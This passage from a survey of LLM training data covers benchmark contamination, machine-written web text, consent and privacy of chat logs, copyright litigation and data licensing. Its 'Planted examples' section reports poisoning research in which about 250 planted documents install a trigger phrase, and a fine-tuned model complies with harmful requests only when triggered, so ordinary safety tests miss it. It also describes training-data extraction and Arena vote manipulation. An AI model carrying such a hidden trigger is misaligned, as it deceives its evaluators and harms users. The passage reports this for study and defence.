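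Removing the overlapping examples cut WildChat's GPT-4 conversations by 5.4% and NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, by 11.3%. Rounds of decontamination during Tulu 3's development lowered scores slightly, as expected if leaked test questions had been raising them.

Counting matching documents can understate leakage in web corpora, because one page can hold many test questions. *FLUX* (2026) found matches in only 243 of about 62 million documents, but 117 of those matching documents accounted for 322 instances of MMLU questions. A match also doesn't necessarily give away the answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that some test questions shared long passages with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, but it was often unclear whether the page revealed the answer.

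N-gram checks miss reworded test questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded or translated test questions could match GPT-4's scores. When a model rewrites web pages into instruction data, it may paraphrase any test questions they contain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, acknowledges that its 8-gram scan would miss such paraphrases.

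Comparing meanings instead of words catches paraphrases but also removes examples that should stay. In *What Should We Remove?* (2026), 88% of the sampled removals were mistakes at a similarity threshold of 0.80, and 20% at 0.95. NVIDIA therefore uses word overlap and similarity of meaning only to find possible matches for its Nemotron 3.5 models, then has Claude Opus 4.6 judge them, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

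### Leakage before instruction tuning

Cleaning the instruction data doesn't help if the base model has already memorized the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then produced other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a misspelling of "example", and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

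The researchers then marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last in the adjusted scores. These scores underestimate ability, because a model may have been able to solve some of the questions it had memorized. But the original scores are no more reliable, and a developer who tunes two of these models on the same instruction data could easily be wrong about why their HumanEval scores differ.

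### Benchmarks made from chat logs

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from tasks in WildChat, which many developers train on. They arranged with the WildChat team to keep those tasks out of the public dataset. This prevents exact leakage as long as every new release leaves out the same tasks. The test still isn't independent of the training data, because the remaining conversations come from the same service and Lin and colleagues deliberately matched WildChat's mix of tasks.

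This familiarity doesn't guarantee a high score, as WildChat's last place in Ichinose and colleagues' comparison showed.

Chatbot Arena has a similar problem because some prompts recur from month to month. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's test. It also knows what sort of questions to expect. When Singh and colleagues improved Arena-Hard results by training on Arena data, this familiarity probably explained more of the gain than the repeated prompts did.

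### Machine-written text on the web

A developer who uses backtranslation to capture human writing may unknowingly train on another chatbot's output, because web pages rarely say whether a model wrote them. Every reply in a chatbot log is also machine-written, but the record usually names the model.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from crawls going back to 2019. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the raw share of flagged pages can be misleading. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of human pages would flag 3% of a web with no AI text. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error, using pages from before 2022 to estimate the false alarms and labelled texts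 to estimate the misses.

The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The analytics company Graphite found that the share among newly published English articles levelled off from early 2025. Both results can be right, because the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more machine text than old ones. But a level share among new articles doesn't by itself explain the faster growth.

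Machine text is less common on sites that many other important sites link to. It appears on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which is mostly small-business and personal sites.

### Training on earlier models' output

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described an effect they called model collapse, which can occur when each model trains on the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first, and later models drift towards a narrow, distorted version of the original data.

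Rare content can get lost when a model trains on another model's replies. Suppose one reply in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and the next model trains on 1,000 replies. The chance that none of them mentions it is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If that happens, the next model has no way to learn the fact, and neither does any model trained only on its output.

In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the result depends on discarding the old data each time. When they kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. In the example, the reply with the unusual fact would stay in every later training set. Keeping the old data is closer to what developers do, since they still have their old crawls and logs.

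The instruction-tuning experiments mostly cover a single generation, in which models trained on rewritten pages usually did better than models trained on the originals, even though rewriting lost some variety. Patel and colleagues cite the collapse research as a reason for copying most of each FineInstructions answer from the page, but copying protects variety only if a person wrote the page.

### Planted examples

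Anyone can publish a web page, and some chatbots whose logs become training data don't require an account. An attacker can use either to plant examples that change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack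 failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data with planted examples that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. Without the trigger the model still refused them, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the problem.

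Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and these results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler one or for a much larger model. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The methods that turn web pages into instruction data discard or rewrite most of what they collect, which may remove some planted text. However, their filters screen for poor writing, not hostile intent.

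Poisoning a model through SFT on chat logs is harder, because the attacker writes only the user's messages and the loss is computed only on the replies. The attacker has even less influence if the developer regenerates the replies. Ratings are more vulnerable to poisoning. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, planted a trigger through the preference data used in RLHF. Min and colleagues (2025) found in simulations based on past Chatbot Arena votes that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. Honest ratings can also have large effects; for example, 572 corrected labels changed how WildReward scored refusals.

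To defend its logs against planted examples, a company can require accounts and limit how many conversations or ratings each one contributes. It can also give less weight to new accounts and check user ratings against a small set from trusted annotators. In a public log such as WildChat, a limit based on hashed IP addresses is easier to get around, since one person can use many addresses.

To defend against planted examples in web text, developers can accept pages only from a list of trusted sites, or cap the number of pages from each site so that no single owner can supply hundreds. Restricting the list to well-connected sites would also reduce machine-written text. However, by Visokay and colleagues' figures, keeping only the most central 1% of domains would discard about 70% of pages, including most of the small sites that give web text its variety. A list of trusted sites also offers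 little protection if strangers can edit or comment on their pages.

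## Consent, privacy and ownership of conversation logs

Requiring an account makes a chat log harder to poison, but it also ties each conversation to someone the company can identify. The company needs some kind of permission to train on that person's words. On most consumer chatbots, this is a setting that is on by default. Jennifer King of Stanford and colleagues examined six US developers' privacy policies in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

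### What consumers agree to

The table compares consumer terms in 2026, using OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's description of its training data.

| Company | Training on chats | How to stop it | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | on by default | turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
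| Anthropic | if the user allows it | turn off the model improvement setting | up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training data |
| Google | on by default for adults | turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months, unless the user changes it |
| Meta | on | an objection form, in some countries | no period stated |

Meta offers the least choice. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reports that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training. According to Fortune (2025), Meta planned to begin training on Europeans' chats with its assistant on May 27, 2025, and sent them a link to an opt-out form. Users elsewhere can delete a chat, and Meta says it won't use deleted chats in future training. Clark (2023) explains in *Privacy Matters* that Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, which means one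 person can release another's messages.

Opting out of training can also mean losing features. Gemini users who opt out lose chat history for new chats, and Google disconnects the chatbot from Gmail, Maps, YouTube and several other services. ChatGPT users keep their chat history when they turn training off.

In Europe, Google's legal basis for training on chats is "legitimate interests", one of several grounds besides consent that EU law allows for using personal data. This gives users a right to object. Google relies on consent for audio and video recordings from Gemini, and that setting is off by default.

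Rating a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's opt-out from training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user rates one reply, the entire conversation may be used for training. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback and may keep them for three years. People who have opted out can therefore still supply preference labels, but mostly through the few conversations they chose to rate.

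There are other exceptions. Whatever a user's usual setting, OpenAI may train on sessions in its Daybreak programme, which gives users access for sensitive security work. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Loizos (2025) reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats until 2025. That August, the company asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow this training. Anthropic later moved the deadline from September 28 to October 8, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

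Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, while Loizos describes it as an opt-out. Both descriptions are defensible. Everyone had to answer, but the switch in the pop-up was already set to "on", so someone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to let their conversations be used for training.

The change covers only new or resumed chats. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the data may include the entire related conversation, so adding one message to an old chat probably makes all of it available for training. If a user later turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats in future training. OpenAI's promise not to train on the chats of people who opt out covers only new conversations.

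### Who reads the chats

At Google, human reviewers read a sample of chats, judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the model to learn from. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects privacy, but it also means Google can't find a reviewed chat when the user deletes the original, so it keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years.

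OpenAI allows some employees and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. If a user opts out, only the reading for model improvement stops. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* reported on an investigation by 404 Media. OpenAI's policy permits the practice, but the news seems to have surprised people who thought of ChatGPT as private.

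King told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there was "very little transparency" about what companies remove from chats before training.

### Business and API customers

Organizations mostly get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, or from its API, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic has a similar rule, and customers who want to share their data can join its Development Partner Program. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and some customers have negotiated zero retention.

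Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to designate some models as "Covered Models" and keep their inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. This provision for review does not itself give the company permission to train on the data.

When a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta can see the conversation and may use the customers' messages to improve its AI.

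Because the defaults differ, companies can learn from plenty of consumer chat in their own logs but much less of the work that large organizations do through business accounts.

### Consent in the public collections

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) describes a chatbot that required users to consent twice before they could use it. The first screen listed what the service would collect and said the data might be used for research and product development, and might be published. A second box asked users to confirm that "my data may be published or shared". Free access to GPT-4 was a strong reason to accept, but users had at least been told that their conversations might be made public.

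ShareGPT's users only pressed a button to get a link that they could show to other people, and researchers later collected the linked conversations for training. Developers disagree about whether this was enough consent. The Tulu 3 team left ShareGPT out for lack of consent, while NVIDIA used its prompts for HelpSteer3.

People can also misjudge how public a shared link is. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results because users had ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI removed the option, saying it made accidental sharing too easy.

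Even WildChat's careful procedure obtained consent only from users. If a user pastes in a colleague's email to have it translated, the colleague has not consented to its collection.

### Personal data and its removal

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined what WildChat users disclosed and found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. It also found details that a search for names and phone numbers would miss, such as sexual preferences and drug habits.

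WildChat's curators removed personal data using Microsoft's detection tool Presidio, name-recognition software and some rules of their own. These covered ten of the collection's 68 languages, but those ten account for most of the conversations.

Removing a name doesn't always hide the person. Suppose a message says, "I'm [NAME], the only vet in a village of 300, and I've just had a hip operation." Anyone who knows the village can identify the vet and learn about the operation. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inference and found that Microsoft Azure's commercial tool for removing identifying details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical case descriptions. Those cases are unusually detailed, so the figure would probably be lower for a typical chat, but a leak would do the most harm in chats about health.

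The privacy risk grows when a reader can link many messages from one person, as WildChat's hashed IP addresses allow. Zhao and colleagues say it is infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual even with these hashes. But searches, which usually reveal less than chats, have been enough to identify someone. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and *New York Times* reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

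### What a trained model retains

A model can reproduce some of the text it was trained on, even though, as Anthropic explains, it doesn't store text like a database and can't look up its training data afterwards. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat a single word forever, after a while it sometimes switched to passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. They confirmed these by matching them to web text, so the experiment doesn't show how much ChatGPT would reveal of its users' chats.

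In a later experiment, *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. Many of the requests the models generated closely resembled examples used in SFT and reinforcement learning. Comparing the texts by meaning revealed at least ten times as many matches as comparing their wording. Magpie generates its prompts with the same method, so some of its synthetic prompts may be near-copies of requests that real people typed.

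Deleting the original chat doesn't help once training has finished. Each training step changes the parameters a little:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, which gives the direction that would increase the loss on the current example, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient depends on the current parameters, which already reflect every earlier example.

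If the author of a training example asks for its removal, subtracting the step it caused does not undo its full effect on the model. For example, a model might have one parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. Training on the numbers 4 and then 8 moves the parameter to 2 and then to 5. Subtracting the first example's step of 2 leaves 3, but a model trained only on the second example would have ended at 4. The results differ because the first example also changed the size of the second step, and in a real model it would affect millions of later steps.

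The reliable way to remove a chat from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive for each request. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the trained model so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but they may only hide it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities left, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove. When the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The adjustments were so small that rounding undid many of them.

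Anthropic says in its policy that a deleted chat won't be used to train future models, but that it remains in models already trained and in training runs already started.

### ChatGPT logs in court

A court can also stop a company from deleting chats. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those its users had asked it to delete. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

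In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case and proposed to search for the relevant ones itself. Wang found that the limited sample, the removal of personal details and an order restricting access gave users enough protection. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

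The publishers' lawyers may use these conversations only for the case, so the orders don't create a new training set. But they show how important the legal exceptions in companies' deletion policies are. The users weren't parties to the lawsuit, and their privacy depends partly on the same kind of automatic removal that performed poorly on medical text.

### The sale of Character.AI

Chat logs can also change owners. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional companions, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026).

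In early December a buyer won Character.AI at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), says the service will continue and user data will move with it. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code governs the sale of a bankrupt company's assets, which can include conversation logs. If the company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a judge can still approve the transfer, but only after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. The law therefore gives some weight to what users were originally told, but it doesn't require each user to consent again, even though people who confided in a companion chatbot had no say in who would later own the company.

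Excluding minors' data protects the group at the centre of the lawsuits against Character.AI. Adults can delete their chats before the transfer, but deletion won't affect models already trained on those chats.

### Who may train on a model's replies

The model's replies in a chat log come with different restrictions from the user's messages. A customer can own a reply and still not be free to train on it. According to ConductAtlas's summary, customers own the outputs under Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025. But Anthropic's 2024 terms forbid customers to use the service to train competing models without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI also lets users own their outputs but forbids them to use those outputs to develop competing models.

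These are contractual promises, so they bind the people who accepted them. Ai2 was an OpenAI customer when it collected WildChat, but a developer who downloads the dataset may have no agreement with OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI could enforce its terms against that developer. Some developers avoid the question by replacing the logged replies, as Jin and colleagues did.

Licences for open-weight models can also restrict how their outputs are used. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any language model other than versions of Llama 3. The Llama 3.1 licence lifted the ban but requires a publicly released model trained on Llama's outputs to have a name beginning with "Llama". A developer who regenerates the replies in a log therefore has to check the licence of the model that writes the new replies as well as the users' consent.

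Distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Chinese officials had defended it during talks in July as a standard technique.

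The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Published experiments offer some support for the second view, because distillation had only a small effect on models' knowledge. However, those experiments used at most about a million replies, mostly from ordinary chat, so they may underestimate what a company could gain from a much larger collection focused on mathematics, coding or agent tasks.

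## Copyright, licences and traceability of web text

Crawlers copy web pages without first getting the writers' explicit consent, so disputes over scraped text depend on other rights. The writer usually holds the copyright. The site has terms of use, and its operator may use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Anyone whose personal details appear on the page may also have rights under data protection law.

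These rights often belong to different people. Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in their posts, as Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* points out, so Reddit has to base most of its lawsuits on other grounds.

EU data protection law covers personal details even if someone has posted them publicly. According to the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests, the legal basis Google uses for chats. They must show that they need the data and that people's rights don't outweigh the developers' interest.

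### Fair use in US courts

US law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. A use with a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

| Case | Training material | Was the training fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | books | yes | highly transformative |
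| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | books | yes | too little evidence of harm to the market |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 2026 | summaries of legal points | no | used to build a competing product |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that the two 2025 decisions each depended on the evidence in the case. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that authors could often win if they showed that machine-written books would crowd out their own.

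In Bartz, Judge William Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated ones, according to his summary as quoted by Barry Sookman (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the settlement at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, before legal fees. The authors gave up claims over past copying, including copying for training, but kept any claims over Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed the approval.

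The settlement offers little to people who write on the web. It covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and hardly anyone registers a forum answer. Without timely registration, a US author can't claim the fixed statutory damages that made the case so expensive for Anthropic. The case also concerned books downloaded from pirate libraries, whereas a web crawler copies public pages.

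The decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) is closer to instruction tuning, because it concerns questions paired with graded answers. Ross Intelligence was building a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for it, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the contractor labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service add to opinions. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

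The appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. It called the use "minimally transformative at best", because Ross was using Westlaw's editorial work to compete with Westlaw (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Turning text into training questions therefore doesn't automatically make the copying fair. But Ross's system only retrieved existing passages, and the court emphasized that the case didn't involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

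The ruling divided groups that speak for authors and publishers. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, welcomed it in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The doctrine could also weaken claims over short factual answers, such as how much vinegar to put in a kettle.

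Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had harmed the emerging market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Alsup had rejected similar reasoning in Bartz. The argument risks being circular, because an unpaid licence fee is a loss only if the developer needed a licence.

More rulings are likely. At a hearing on October 30, 2026, the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

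### Robots.txt, bot detection and site terms

Robots.txt lists the parts of a site that particular crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work, by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein rejected the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. He also refused to let Ziff Davis file an amended version. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that scrapers could cite the ruling against other claims, such as trespass.

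A technical barrier gives a site a stronger case. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping companies got past Google's bot detection and collected almost three billion pages of search results containing Reddit material in two weeks. Reddit is also suing Perplexity, which allegedly used SerpApi's tool to supply its answer engine. Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He rejected SerpApi and Perplexity's argument that a barrier can't control access if people can still see the content, comparing the system to a door that uses facial recognition to let in only residents. The alleged use was retrieval, not training, but a company that bypassed such a barrier to collect training data could face the same claim.

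In its case against Anthropic, Reddit relies mainly on its user agreement. It alleges that Anthropic's bots kept scraping Reddit while the company said publicly that it respected robots.txt. Anthropic says Reddit is making a "quintessential" copyright claim and notes that Reddit doesn't own the posts (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025)). The distinction matters because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

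In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to a California state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that this settles where the case will be heard, not who wins. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Thompson found that all five claims involved something beyond copying, such as how Anthropic had gained access. Engelmayer took the opposite view of two similar claims:

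| Reddit's claim | Against Anthropic, California law | Against SerpApi and Perplexity, New York law |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of user agreement | separate from copyright | not part of the case |
| Unjust enrichment | separate from copyright | dismissed as a copyright claim |
| Unfair competition | separate from copyright | dismissed as a copyright claim |
| Bypassing access controls under the DMCA | not part of the case | may proceed |

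The facts and state laws differ, but a developer can't yet assume that winning on fair use would end a dispute over scraping.

Robots.txt has more legal weight in the EU. A 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out. For online content, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt.

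### Missing licences and closing sites

Developers who use existing datasets often can't tell what permission they have. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. They reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. By tracing datasets back to their creators, the team reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. The correct licences were often stricter than the ones the sites listed.

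Even a correct licence may cover only the work of compiling the dataset. The group's later audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), traced the datasets back to the sources of their content. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions.

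*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in three training corpora, including C4. In the year to April 2024, new robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of C4's text, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so a crawler that follows every robots.txt file may still break the terms of many sites.

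These restrictions don't remove text from older crawls, so developers who already have copies have an advantage. They also make new web data less representative, because well-maintained sites are restricting crawlers fastest. Since July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, which replaces a request not to crawl with a technical barrier.

### A forum answer's path into a training set

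Stack Exchange publishes users' posts under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, CC BY-SA. Anyone may copy or adapt a post, even commercially, if they credit the author, indicate any changes and release adaptations under the same or a compatible licence. Posts from before April 8, 2011 are under version 2.5, those from then until May 2, 2018 are under version 3.0, and those since then are under version 4.0.

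A typical pipeline might treat it like this:

| Step | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | the whole page, its address and the crawl date | nothing |
| Extracting the text | her words and usually the address | her username, the posting date and the licence notice |
| Backtranslation | her words, with a generated instruction | the original question, and the address if the new file has no field for it |
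| Rewriting | her advice, in a model's words | the wording that could lead a reader back to her |
| Publishing the dataset | the finished pair, under a licence the compiler chose | any sign that share-alike terms might apply |

When software extracts an answer from a web page, it removes the author, date and licence along with the menus and advertisements, because they sit outside the answer's text. A developer who still has the URL can look these details up again, unless the post has been deleted. Without the URL, a developer can search for distinctive phrases from the answer, but this may fail if a language model has since rewritten the text.

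A developer who loses the licence notice hasn't necessarily broken the licence. Creative Commons conditions apply only when copyright law requires permission, so they wouldn't restrict training that counts as fair use. Publishing the pair is riskier, because anyone can then read the answer without seeing who wrote it. A rewrite that keeps only the facts may not need permission, since copyright doesn't protect facts, but a close paraphrase might. A FineInstructions answer is even easier to trace to the writer's wording, because most of it is copied word for word from the page.

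Removing marta_k's name could give her another claim, under section 1202 of the DMCA. This section protects copyright management information, which includes the author's name and, as *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) explains, a work's licence or terms of use. To win, she would have to show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, that removing this information would lead to or hide infringement.

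In Doe v. GitHub, programmers claim that AI systems trained on their code produce similar code without the original's author and licence information. Many courts have applied an "identicality rule", under which such a claim can succeed only for exact copies. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, supports the rule and argues that Congress didn't create a general right to attribution. The Authors Guild and publishers' associations filed a brief supporting the programmers. The appeals court heard the case in February 2026 and had not ruled by May, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. If the court adopts the rule, marta_k would have a stronger claim over the extracted text than over the rewritten reply.

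To keep the answer traceable, the training record would need:

- the post's address and ID, her username, the posting date and the licence version
- the crawl date, with the site's robots.txt file and terms from that day
- the original text, linked to every later version
- the names of the models that wrote the instruction and rewrote the reply, with their prompts

With this record, a developer could credit marta_k or find every pair based on her answer if she deleted it. But her username may be personal data, so the developer would have to protect the record as well.

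### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers pretraining and later stages such as fine-tuning.

| Source | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Scraped data | names of the company's crawlers, how they behave, collection dates, types of content and the main domains |
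| User data | whether the company trained on users' interactions with the model or its other services, and which services |
| Licensed data | whether the company has commercial licences from rights holders, and for which kinds of content |
| Synthetic data | whether it used AI-generated data, and which models on the market produced it |

For scraped data, the company must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. In the template, the company also describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining.

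marta_k might learn from such a summary that a company had scraped her forum, but not whether it had used her answer. The summary could also list the rewritten version of her answer under synthetic data, where readers wouldn't see its connection to the forum. A ChatGPT user could find out that OpenAI trains on chats but couldn't check whether it had used a particular conversation.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That delay doesn't apply to the summary, which comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026.

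### Paying for access

Reddit and Stack Exchange both sell access to their posts. In its 2024 filing for a stock market listing, Reddit valued the data licensing contracts it signed that January at $203 million over two to three years. It has agreements with Google and OpenAI. Stack Overflow, the company that runs Stack Exchange, announced deals with the same two companies in 2024 but did not give prices.

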